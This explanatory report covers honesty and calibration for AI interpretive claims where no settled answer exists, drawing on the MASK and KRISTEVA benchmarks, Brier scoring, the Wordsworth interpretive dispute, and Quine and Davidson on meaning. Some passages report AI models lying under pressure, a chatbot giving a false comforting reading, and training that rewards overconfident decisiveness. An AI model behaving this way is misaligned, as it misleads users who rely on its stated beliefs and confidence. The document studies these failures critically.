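# Honesty and Calibration in Interpretive Claims Without Settled Ground Truth

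## What interpretive claims are and what confidence in them could be checked against

Suppose a user pastes a friend's message, "Fine. Let's talk soon.", into an AI chatbot and asks what the friend meant. The chatbot answers that the friend is probably annoyed and wants some time alone. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) describe requests like this as an everyday use of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and ask whether the user has enough evidence to justify any answer at all.

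The chatbot's reply is an interpretive claim, which is a statement about what a text means or about what a person meant, wanted or intended. "The friend is annoyed" is one reading of the message. On another reading, the friend is content and busy. People make the same kind of claim about poems, statutes and long silences. Such claims often lack a ground truth, an accepted answer to check them against. This raises the question of what an AI system may honestly assert, and how confidently.

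Most tests of AI systems avoid this difficulty by setting the correct answer in advance. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel, for this reason. A typical test has a predefined correct answer, for instance about which character in a conversation knows which fact. A high score reveals little about how the same model interprets an ambiguous message such as "Fine. Let's talk soon."

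### Why the answer may be missing

Sometimes a fact exists but nobody present can determine it. For example, the friend was annoyed while typing, but the user can't tell from four words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a related case, in which a question has a determinate answer but the means of answering it are incomplete. A murder inquiry stalls because the suspect has an identical twin. Some such cases became solvable once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, a phone call to the friend might settle whether they were annoyed.

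In other cases several readings are equally legitimate, and more evidence would not reduce them to one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the green light at the end of Daisy's dock. A tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, an education non-profit, explained the light as Gatsby's yearning for the past and hope of reuniting with Daisy. That is a good reading, but the paper argues that the chatbot was wrong to treat an open symbol as settled.

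An interpretive question may also have no correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no inquiry could settle whether removing one head from a two-headed man counts as decapitating him, because past use of the word fits either answer. It quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1902 attributed such uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not the interpreter's ignorance. The user would be in a similar position if a friend had typed "Fine" in a hurry, with no particular attitude.

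The user cannot tell from the message alone which of these situations holds. Yuan and colleagues chose their test scenarios partly because nobody could verify the other person's intention at the time, which is true whether the intention was hidden or absent. It is also a mistake to give up too early on a question that seems to have no answer. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, for example, though the question of where it begins can seem unanswerable.

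### Ambiguity and vagueness

A single word can be unclear because it is ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, or because it is vague, with one meaning that has blurred edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of a word that is ambiguous but not obviously vague, and "is bald" as an example of the reverse. Both differ from a lack of detail. "My aunt" doesn't specify which parent's sister she is, but "aunt" has only one meaning there. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after someone settles on emotional harm, some cases will be borderline.

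In the friend's message, "Fine" is ambiguous because it can express approval or resignation, and "soon" is vague because it has no sharp limit. The friend can clear up "Fine" by saying which sense was intended, but intending "soon" to mean "within 72 hours" doesn't make that its literal meaning.

Ambiguity and vagueness also affect confidence differently. The fact that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal is no reason to doubt that all bachelors are men. But someone who believes that a ferry is seaworthy has reason to be less confident after learning that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy". So an interpreter can specify which sense of an ambiguous word they mean and then make a confident claim, whereas a borderline case calls for less confidence even when every relevant fact is known.

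### Honesty and truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define an honest AI system as one that asserts only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that asserts only what is true. In their example, a company spokesperson tells the public something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but her statement is not truthful. A true statement can also be dishonest, as when a chatbot believes a user's friend is annoyed but says "your friend is happy" to comfort the user, and the friend turns out to be happy.

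Terms for honesty vary between sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what one believes, which this report calls honesty. It also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as a breach of honesty. A hedge, wording such as "probably" or "one reading is" that signals less than full confidence, can therefore be dishonest when the speaker has no such doubt.

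Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. They would penalise "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Applying this standard requires a way to judge what is false, which we lack for interpretive claims. Honesty looks easier to apply to these claims, since it depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, not on whether it is true.

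In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured models' honesty separately from their accuracy. They asked a model about a proposition several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer to be its belief. They then put the model under pressure to say something else and recorded a lie when its statement contradicted that belief. To measure accuracy, they compared the belief with the known facts. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less honest (−0.60), so honesty and accuracy do differ in practice.

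Ren and colleagues left out every question whose answer is subjective or widely debated. Their definition of lying did not require this, because it doesn't depend on ground truth. It does depend on the model having a stable belief, and their procedure records "no belief" when a model's answers to neutral prompts conflict. If a model read a friend as annoyed on one try and busy on the next, it would have no recorded belief, so its statement could not be counted as a lie.

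### Calibration and the Brier score

A chatbot that says someone is "probably annoyed" has expressed a degree of belief. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such claims turn out right. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events given a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialize. A single claim therefore can't be tested for calibration, which requires a series of claims and a record of what happened.

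The usual way to score such a series comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His remedy was to score the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In its simplest form, for a claim that is either right (1) or wrong (0), the loss is

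$$(\text{stated probability} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

and a lower loss is better. Suppose the true chance that the claim is right is 0.6. A forecaster who states 0.6 loses 0.16 when the claim is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24.$$

A forecaster who overstates the case and says 0.8 can expect

$$0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.28.$$

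If an event has true chance $p$ and a forecaster states probability $q$, the expected loss is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The forecaster can affect only the second term, which is zero only when $q = p$, so the best strategy is to report an honest estimate of $p$.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, as it does here. Some plausible alternatives are not proper. If the loss were the gap itself instead of its square, a forecaster who was 60 percent sure would have an average loss of 0.48 from stating 0.6 but only 0.40 from stating 1, and so would do best to claim certainty.

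Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Brier printed ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His original scale adds the errors for rain and no rain, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecaster scored 0.19 by telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. Similarly, a chatbot could say of every message that there was a 40 percent chance the sender was annoyed. It would be well calibrated if 40 percent of the senders were annoyed, but it wouldn't help users tell which ones.

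### What could stand in for the outcome

Each of these calculations requires someone to record an outcome as 1 or 0. For rain, an observer looks outside. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that a model cannot supply the outcome for its own answers and that the check needs an external source of ground truth. For an interpretive claim, there are four candidates for what determines the outcome, including the possibility that nothing does.

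The most obvious check on an interpretation is what the author or agent intended. If a chatbot says a friend's message sounds annoyed, the user can ring the friend and ask, and if the friend says "yes, I was annoyed", the reading is scored as 1. After a few hundred such calls, one could see whether the readings the chatbot gave with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time. This is the ideal check where a fact exists, though friends forget, and some will give a kinder account than the true one. It works less well if the friend had no settled attitude while typing, since the friend may then form one only when asked. In literature and law, people also dispute whether the author's intention determines the meaning at all.

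Confidence in an interpretation could be checked against the judgments of competent readers, who are easier to consult than authors because many authors are dead. For example, one could show a friend's message to a hundred people and count how many think the friend is annoyed. But this tests whether readers would think the friend is annoyed, and ninety of the hundred could be wrong if the friend writes like that to everybody. Where several readings are legitimate, the split among readers may be what an interpreter ought to report. Somebody still has to decide who counts as competent, and whether calibration to raters (the people who label texts for AI developers) means matching the majority's reading or the proportion of raters who chose each reading.

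Confidence might instead be checked against the evidence available to whoever makes the claim. Here the evidence is four words with no tone of voice, so "certainly annoyed" would be unjustified even if the friend later confirmed it. Anthropic takes roughly this approach, asking that a model's uncertainty be based on evidence and sound reasoning, and that the model convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The second requirement is easier to measure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines "faithful calibration" as 1 minus the average gap, across sentences, between how decisive the wording sounds to people and how confident the model is internally. If a model is 0.6 confident and writes "clearly annoyed", which readers take to mean 0.95 confidence, the gap is 0.35, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the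 friend felt.

If a score measures only whether a model's wording matches its confidence, a model that is 0.95 confident in a reading based on four words gets a perfect score for writing "clearly". Checking whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other won't expose the error either. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities fit together and who updates them by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated, but that expectation isn't evidence that the forecaster is. Judging whether confidence fits the evidence requires an independent view of how strongly the evidence supports the reading, and when the reading is disputed, that view may be disputed too.

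Finally, there may be no correct answer to check an interpretation against. In that case, "60 percent" does not forecast anything, so it cannot be badly calibrated. Changing it to 50 percent would not help, since even odds still imply that one answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that when a dispute depends on a case that no inquiry could settle, both sides should become agnostic. An honest interpreter can still list the readings that the words allow and those they exclude, and can answer from within a practice. For example, Anthropic says Claude may simply answer a question about what a tarot card means, because the context makes clear that Claude is not vouching for tarot. If the answer is taken as a claim about what tarot readers think the card means, it can be checked.

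### How developers train chatbots

Chatbot training uses raters' preferences as a substitute for the outcome. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, so it imitates what people write, including their errors. Evans and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Next, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers as the raters would. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. No such check exists for what the friend meant, so training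 relies on what raters prefer, whereas a weather forecast can be checked against whether it rained. If raters like decisive answers, the chatbot learns to be decisive about four words. Even on questions that do have answers, according to *Position*, language models are often overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

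## A disputed poem and whether a text has one correct reading

William Wordsworth wrote "A slumber did my spirit seal" in 1798 and published it two years later in *Lyrical Ballads*, the collection he shared with Samuel Taylor Coleridge. It has eight lines. In the first four, the speaker remembers having "no human fears", because a girl seemed to him "a thing that could not feel / The touch of earthly years". She dies between the stanzas. The last four lines describe her as she is now, without motion or force, neither hearing nor seeing:

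> Rolled round in earth's diurnal course,
> With rocks, and stones, and trees.

"Diurnal" means daily, so the turning earth carries her body round with it. Critics disagree on how the speaker feels about this. The author died in 1850, so neither the critics nor a chatbot asked what the poem means can check with him.

The American critic Cleanth Brooks found the ending horrifying. On his reading, the lover is shocked by how inert she is, as he describes in the line "No motion has she now, no force." Brooks thinks she seems more dead being whirled about by something else than she would lying still. She is whirled about along with a tree fixed to one spot and stones that were never alive. The girl who seemed safe from "earthly years" is now caught in the earth's rotation, which measures time.

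F. W. Bateson, an English critic, read the same two lines as consoling. He found a single mood in the poem, building to a climax when the girl joins the life of nature. In his reading, she is more alive now that she is dead than she was as a mere human "thing", and there is grandeur in her place among the rocks, stones and trees.

### Hirsch's argument for what the author meant

The American literary theorist E. D. Hirsch, in *Objective Interpretation* (1960), set these readings side by side because he thought a reader could not choose between them from the words alone. He considered three ways of keeping both. Brooks's reading might include Bateson's, with nature's grandeur as part of the bitter irony. Bateson's might include Brooks's, with the final affirmation overcoming the shock. Or the poem might be ambivalent, with each critic seeing half of it. Hirsch rejected all three because a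 reading includes a judgement about emphasis, and Brooks stresses lifelessness where Bateson stresses life. If Wordsworth gave the two equal weight, both critics are wrong. An ambiguous poem can still have one correct description, which is that it is ambiguous in that particular way.

Hirsch needed something besides the words to choose between the readings, because he thought the same words could have many meanings and took on a particular one only when somebody meant it. "That's a great idea" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on what the speaker means. He concluded that a poem means what its author meant by it, a view called intentionalism. He also held that interpreters can never be certain they have recovered that meaning and can only show that one reading is more probable than its rivals.

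Hirsch proposed four tests of how probable a reading is. The language of the time must allow the reading, the reading must account for every part of the text, and it must suit the genre. Several readings usually pass these three tests, so the fourth is which reading is most coherent. This last test is circular, because readers use a guess about the whole to decide what the parts mean, then cite the parts in support of the guess. Students cling to mistaken readings for this reason, and rereading only makes them surer. A chatbot that defends an interpretation by quoting lines back to the user can make the same mistake. Hirsch's remedy was to look for independent evidence of how the author tended to think.

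Most mourners grieve at a lover's burial, and the poem mentions no heaven to soften that grief, which favours Brooks's reading. But Wordsworth in 1799 probably regarded rocks and trees as alive, parts of an undying nature to which the dead return. Hirsch therefore judged Bateson's reading somewhat more probable, though he thought Bateson had neglected the bleakness of "no motion" and "no force". He also allowed that Brooks might be right, since poets don't always write in character. He later conceded, in a passage Nagao quotes in *On Authorial Intention* (1991), that a fuller examination "might reverse the verdict" or show that the evidence supported no clear choice.

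Both critics may also be wrong. Hugh Sykes Davies proposed that "She" refers to the poet's own spirit, the nearest earlier noun the pronoun could refer to. The poem never names a girl, and scholars connect it with Wordsworth's "Lucy" poems largely because he printed it next to two of them. Nagao finds Davies's reading implausible but strangely coherent, and useful because people who know the famous quarrel forget that there are other options. Anyone who gives Bateson's reading 60 percent and Brooks's 40 has left no probability for Davies's reading, or for one in which the poem's moods are evenly balanced.

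One objection to intentionalism is that it lets authors mean anything they like. If Wordsworth had privately meant a shipwreck, the poem would be about a shipwreck. Hirsch answered that an author's meaning counts only to the extent that readers can work it out under the norms of the language. He interpreted those norms generously. T. S. Eliot had mocked Edgar Allan Poe for writing "immemorial" when he meant memorable, and Hirsch replied that everybody understands what Poe meant.

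A harder case arises if Wordsworth had no settled attitude, because the method would then rank candidates for a fact that doesn't exist. Some philosophers doubt that such facts always exist even for living speakers. Hirsch accepted that a sufficiently muddled text has no determinate meaning, but his ranking of Brooks's and Bateson's readings depends on this poem having one.

### Whether the author's intention should count

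In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley had already argued against consulting the poet. They distinguished poems from practical messages. A message such as "Fine. Let's talk soon." succeeds only if the reader works out what the sender meant. They argued that a poem belongs to the public once the poet releases it, and that readers should look for its meaning in its words, its grammar and literary conventions. Readers should also attribute its thoughts to a dramatic speaker before attributing them to Wordsworth.

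A critic who holds this view, anti-intentionalism, would set aside a letter in which Coleridge guessed that Wordsworth had imagined his sister's death, and would rely on the poem's words. One of them, "thing", is almost a compliment in the first stanza and becomes literally true of a corpse in the second, which supports Brooks's reading. "Rolled round" doesn't much support either critic's reading, since it suits a helpless tumbling and a stately procession equally well.

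Hirsch objects that the public language permits both readings, so it can't settle which is correct. An anti-intentionalist can reply that the poem may support both. But it is hard to interpret a poem without relying on evidence about its author. When A. E. Housman angrily denied that his poem "1887" mocked patriotism, Wimsatt dismissed the denial and pointed to the sceptical character of Housman's other poems. Nagao argues that Wimsatt was following Hirsch's own procedure, preferring good evidence of the author's attitude to bad. A defender of Wimsatt could reply that anyone can read Housman's other poems, whereas his denial was private testimony.

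The philosopher Jerrold Levinson made the difference between public and private evidence central to his theory, hypothetical intentionalism. Under this theory, a poem means what a well-informed audience would most reasonably suppose its author intended, given the text, the author's published work and the circumstances of publication. Such an audience would know Wordsworth's "Tintern Abbey", in which a spirit "rolls through all things". That line makes "Rolled round" sound less like an empty whirl, so the audience would probably lean towards Bateson's reading.

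Hirsch reached the same verdict by a similar route. If someone found a diary in which Wordsworth said he meant the ending as pure horror, Hirsch would have to change his mind, but Levinson would not. For Levinson, the poem's meaning is the best hypothesis about what the poet meant that readers can form from public evidence, even if that hypothesis is false. Critics object that people form hypotheses to find out what is true, so it seems perverse to keep one known to be false. Levinson replies that authors publish poems for readers who have no access to their diaries.

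### What readers bring to the text

Both of these theories require a modern reader to take up a standpoint from around 1800. In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer denied that anyone could do this completely. He argued that people understand a text through expectations they already hold, which he called prejudices, though he did not think they were all bad. He described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook and the text's meet and change. A reader who has seen photographs of the earth from space will picture "rolled round" in a way Wordsworth could not. A reader who regards matter as dead will feel the chill Brooks found in the poem more readily than one who thinks nature is divine.

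Hirsch saw this as an argument against written communication in general. As Nagao explains the worry, if readers can't set their prejudices aside, they can't understand past writers or each other. Gadamer answers that prejudices can change. A text can surprise readers and force them to revise their expectations, as when somebody expecting a love poem reaches "She neither hears nor sees". Hirsch conceded that theory alone could not settle the matter, because nobody can be certain in any given case whether a reader has reproduced the author's meaning.

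Stanley Fish, an American literary theorist, thought the constraints on reading came from the groups readers belong to. In his 1980 book *Is There a Text in This Class?* he described leaving a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and telling his next class, who were studying religious verse, that it was a poem. The students readily found religious symbolism in it. Fish concluded that "interpretive communities", groups with shared habits of reading, produce the features that their members seem to discover. On this account, Brooks found irony because he belonged to the New Critics, who prized it, and a scholar trained on Wordsworth's philosophy finds the life of nature for the same kind of reason. Each community also decides whether "Tintern Abbey" counts as evidence, so in Fish's view no neutral judge could settle the dispute.

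It seems to follow that a whole community could never be wrong. If every critic decided that "diurnal" meant sorrowful, Fish would seem to have no grounds for correcting them. He replied that everyone always belongs to some community and can call a reading mistaken, and give reasons, from within it. He added that communities change as people persuade each other. He denied only that anyone could judge from outside every community.

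### One right reading or many

The philosopher Michael Krausz uses "singularism" for the view that a work has exactly one correct interpretation and "multiplism" for the view that it can have several, even incompatible ones. Hirsch was a singularist. Krausz defends multiplism for many works of art. The obvious objection is that the poem's ending can't both be consoling and not be consoling. Krausz avoids this contradiction by calling such readings admissible instead of true. Good reasons support each reading, but none is strong enough to rule out the other. A critic can therefore prefer Bateson's reading, and explain why, without saying that Brooks made a mistake.

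Robert Stecker, another philosopher, points out that critics have different aims. "Wordsworth meant the ending as consolation" and "a reader can take the ending as horror" could both be true, and could be combined into a longer true statement. A poem can therefore have many acceptable readings and still have a single complete truth about it. This explanation doesn't seem to fit Brooks and Bateson, who appear to be answering the same question about the same two lines. If they are, Stecker can accept that at most one of them is right.

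Hirsch dissolved some disagreements by distinguishing "meaning", which is what the author meant, from "significance", which is the relation between that meaning and anything else, such as a reader's life. Nagao applies this distinction to Keats's "To Autumn". J. M. Murry found in the poem the wisdom that "ripeness is all", and F. R. Leavis objected that Keats was writing about the physical ripeness of autumn. On Nagao's account, Leavis was describing the poem's meaning and Murry its significance within Keats's life, so they did not disagree. People ordinarily use "meaning" for both. First Things' *Meaning and Significance* points out that Hirsch himself once wrote "new meanings" where his theory required new significance.

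Some of the differences between readings may also be temporary. Louise Rosenblatt, who studied how readers respond to literature, held that different readings could be equally acceptable. Nagao replies that readers who compare notes and revise must be revising towards something, which he takes to be the more probable reading. That doesn't quite follow, because two readers can each end up with a better-supported account and still disagree.

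### What a chatbot asserts about a poem

Gordon (1980) summarises Hirsch as holding that a text doesn't determine which standard its readers should use to judge interpretations, so they have to choose one. "This poem means X" is an incomplete claim until the speaker has made that choice. Suppose a chatbot says, "The ending of this poem is consoling."

| View | What the chatbot asserts | What makes it true or false | When it is overconfident |
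|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionalism | Wordsworth meant consolation | What Wordsworth meant as he wrote | It sounds certain when the evidence only leans that way |
| Anti-intentionalism | The words and conventions make the ending consoling | What the public language supports | It passes over "no motion" and "no force" |
| Hypothetical intentionalism | An informed audience would suppose that Wordsworth meant consolation | How the rival hypotheses fare on public evidence | It calls a close contest clear |
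| Gadamer's view | The ending consoles a reader who has let the text challenge their expectations | Whether the reading survives that challenge | It presents one period's understanding as final |
| Interpretive communities | A certain group of readers would accept this reading | That group's standards | It speaks for all readers |
| Multiplism | Good reasons make this reading admissible | Whether those reasons hold up | It implies that Brooks's reading is excluded |
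| Stecker's view | The ending is consoling in the sense that the critic's aim requires | The facts relevant to that aim | It treats the answer to one question as the answer to all |

The chatbot could honestly make any of these claims if it believed it. But it would be wrong to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another, for instance by taking the share of scholars who prefer Bateson's reading as the probability that Wordsworth intended it. The chatbot can avoid much of this confusion by saying, "Wordsworth's other poems suggest that he meant this as consolation, though many readers hear horror."

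The Khan Academy chatbot's answer about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* mixes a claim about Gatsby's feelings with a claim about what the light means in the book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues quote the chatbot as saying that the light "represents my yearning", and "my" suggests that it was speaking as Gatsby. The novel strongly supports the first claim, but the second is incomplete, because on the last page the narrator also connects the light with a future that recedes from everyone. Since "represents" is a critic's word, a student could easily mistake Gatsby's view for an interpretation of the whole novel. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate how students might lose practice at interpreting for themselves, but a single tutorial exchange can't show how often that happens.

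### Grading and sharing interpretations by AI

Developers usually measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) built *KRISTEVA*, the first benchmark for close reading, which is the practice of arguing from details of wording to a claim about a text. They started with 49 exam essays from an introductory university literature course and dropped those with grades below 80 percent. One language model extracted correct answers from the remaining essays, and another wrote most of the wrong options. The course instructor checked that each correct answer could be paired with three less reasonable alternatives. The finished benchmark has 1,331 multiple-choice questions of 11 types.

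Nineteen models, all from early 2025 or before, scored between 49.7 and 69.7 percent, while guessing would score about 25. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a small subset of the questions and scored 61.5, 65.4 and 74.7 percent. Sui and colleagues report that humans beat the models on 10 of the 11 question types, but they compare the best human on each type with the best model. The students' weighted average was 65.6 percent, below the top model's 69.7.

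Scoring with a fixed key assumes that one option is the most reasonable, but Sui and colleagues acknowledge that several answers could be correct. The assumption causes little trouble when a question asks where in a passage a stylistic feature occurs. Most models and all three students scored above 90 percent on these questions. Other questions asked which historical or literary context mattered most to a passage. On those, guessing would score 33.3 percent, the best models scored 35.7, and the students averaged 25.1, with one scoring zero and another 66.7. The students answered few of these questions, so chance may explain some of the spread. But we would also expect such a spread if the key recorded one essay writer's defensible opinion. A model whose confidence matched its score on KRISTEVA would be calibrated to one classroom's standards, and could still be overconfident about what a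 passage means.

Users mostly encounter AI interpretations while trying to read something themselves. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 400 US adults. Each participant read three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", and explained the effect of a striking word, a revealing line and an element of style in each. One group worked alone, a second saw one interpretation by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third could open three. Trained graders scored the quality of the participants' interpretations from 1 to 5.

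People working alone averaged 1.65. Seeing one AI interpretation raised scores by an estimated 0.87 points, and access to three raised them by 0.59. Some of this gain came from participants submitting GPT-4o's text as their answer. In the single-interpretation group, participants whose answers matched the AI's text completely averaged 3.56, close to the 4.00 that graders gave GPT-4o. But people in that group who said they had not used the AI still averaged 2.19, so just seeing an example seems to have helped.

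The single interpretation also increased participants' enjoyment, their appreciation of the poems and their confidence in interpreting them. Three interpretations did not significantly increase any of these, and they reduced confidence among people who had taken a humanities course at college. One participant felt that after the AI's answer "there was not anything else for me to say". In 42 percent of cases, people with access to three interpretations looked only at the one already on the screen.

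This is a problem for the idea that a chatbot can be honest about an open question simply by listing several answers, since users may not read the list. But the three interpretations were mostly about different features of a poem, whereas Brooks and Bateson gave rival accounts of the same lines. Zhi and colleagues also measured people's confidence in their own ability, not whether seeing a single interpretation led them to think it was the only one.

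*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, September 2026) proposed benchmarks that would accept more than one answer. It starts from the premise that scholars can reject an interpretation and still recognise that it is well argued. Expert graders would first check for plain errors, such as invented quotations. They would then judge how well the evidence supports the reading and how the answer treats alternatives, and separately rate how plausible they find the reading. Counting votes for each reading would not be enough, because a reading's popularity does not show how well it is argued. The graders would also challenge the model to see whether it gives up a sound reading just because someone objects. Hershcovich and colleagues have yet to test whether experts can apply this scheme reliably.

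Hershcovich and colleagues take their example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". The comparison could point to her approaching death, or gently mock her for inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects a city. They think both readings can be right, so graders would score each separately. Where readings exclude each other, each grader would divide 100 percent among them.

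Somebody would have to choose between these two forms before grading readings of "A slumber did my spirit seal". Hirsch thought the readings exclude each other, so his graders would divide 100 percent among those of Bateson, Brooks and Davies and any others they thought possible. Krausz's graders could give both Brooks and Bateson high marks. A chatbot that said Bateson was probably right and Brooks probably wrong might do well with Hirsch's graders but lose marks with Krausz's for dismissing a good reading.

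## A field linguist and whether there is a fact about what a speaker means

Hirsch's method for interpreting poems assumes that Wordsworth meant something definite by the poem's last two lines, even though nobody can ask him now. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that speakers always mean something definite, even when they are alive and can answer questions. He imagined a linguist trying to learn the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation.

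### What the linguist can find out

The linguist can't test this translation just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The man says only one of them at a time, so the linguist would never learn that he would also have accepted "Animal" whenever he said "Rabbit". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the man says yes or no. The linguist also has to work out which responses mean "yes" and "no". If the man usually responds with "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat the man's own remarks back to him, and whichever response he normally gives is probably "yes".

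Suppose the man accepts and rejects "Gavagai?" in the same situations in which an English speaker would accept and reject "Rabbit?". Quine then says that the two sentences have the same "stimulus meaning". The match won't be perfect. The local people might know of a fly that hovers near rabbits, and so recognise a rabbit from a movement in the grass that means nothing to the linguist. But the claim that the two sentences roughly match is an ordinary hypothesis that further questions could refute.

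A harder problem is what the word "gavagai" refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are the undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker who meant rabbit parts or rabbit stages would say yes and no on exactly the same occasions as one who meant rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of one.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the translation, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has to ask in the man's language, using an expression already translated as "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a man talking about parts would also say yes. The linguist can keep each translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation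 of other words to fit. In practice linguists would choose "rabbit", on the grounds that short words usually name whole, conspicuous things. Quine accepted this as a working rule but denied that it was a law of how people speak.

### Too little evidence, or no fact

So far, the example shows that the evidence underdetermines the translation, meaning that more than one translation fits the evidence. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is true of every science. Different physical theories can fit the same observations, and we still think there are facts about tables and trees. Likewise, the man might mean one definite thing that the linguist cannot discover.

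Quine made a stronger claim, which he called the indeterminacy of translation. When the linguist chooses "rabbit" over "rabbit part", he wrote, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his answer to Chomsky. If we accept a physical theory and everything it tells us about the world, that settles the facts about temperature, because temperature depends on how molecules move. Quine thought physical facts must settle every genuine question in this way. For questions of meaning, he took the relevant physical facts to be what people are disposed to say and do. Even a complete list of those facts would fit both translations, so he concluded that neither is uniquely correct.

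This argument assumes that only behaviour counts. If something in the man's brain represented whole rabbits and not their parts, that might be the missing fact. Quine considered a similar reply about bilingual speakers, whose brains might store a pairing between the sentences of their two languages. He answered that a second bilingual could store a different pairing and still speak each language just as the first does. A critic can object that this answer assumes a difference in the brain affects meaning only if it shows up in speech.

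Quine also never produced two complete rival translations of a real language, which he said would mean doing the whole translation twice. The choice between "rabbit" and "rabbit part" seems harmless, because "there's a rabbit" and "there's an undetached rabbit part" are true on the same occasions. But Quine believed that for more theoretical sentences, rival translations could differ on whether a speaker had said something true. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that Quine's argument for this wider claim fails unless it relies on the conclusion of the rabbit example.

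### Inferring belief and meaning together

Quine's student Donald Davidson extended the problem to what speakers believe. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible, but you can only reach it by assuming something about what he believes.

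An interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's language has a harder version of this problem. The speaker accepts a sentence as true because of both what it means to them and what they believe, but the interpreter sees only that they accept it. The interpreter needs to know the speaker's beliefs to work out what the sentence means, but can't learn those beliefs in any detail without understanding the speaker's words.

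Davidson's solution was to begin by assuming that speakers are right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. If people accept a certain sentence when it is raining and reject it when it is dry, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. After working out enough sentences this way, the interpreter can start to notice where a speaker is mistaken. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson later split the principle into two, one that treats the speaker's beliefs as largely true and another that treats the speaker as largely rational. In both cases the interpreter judges what is true or rational.

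Davidson thought charity is "forced on us", because without a background of agreement an interpreter couldn't identify any particular belief as false. Charity leaves room for speakers' errors that the interpreter can explain, such as misidentifying a boat in fog.

### What charity allows about motives

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should attribute mostly true beliefs and reasonably consistent attitudes to a speaker. These attitudes need not include kind motives, as a "charitable" interpretation would in everyday speech. A man who lies to his neighbour because he wants the neighbour's money and believes him to be rich and trusting can meet both conditions, and his behaviour is perfectly intelligible. The interpreter therefore has reason to reject a motive that makes no sense of what a person does, but not to reject one because it is selfish.

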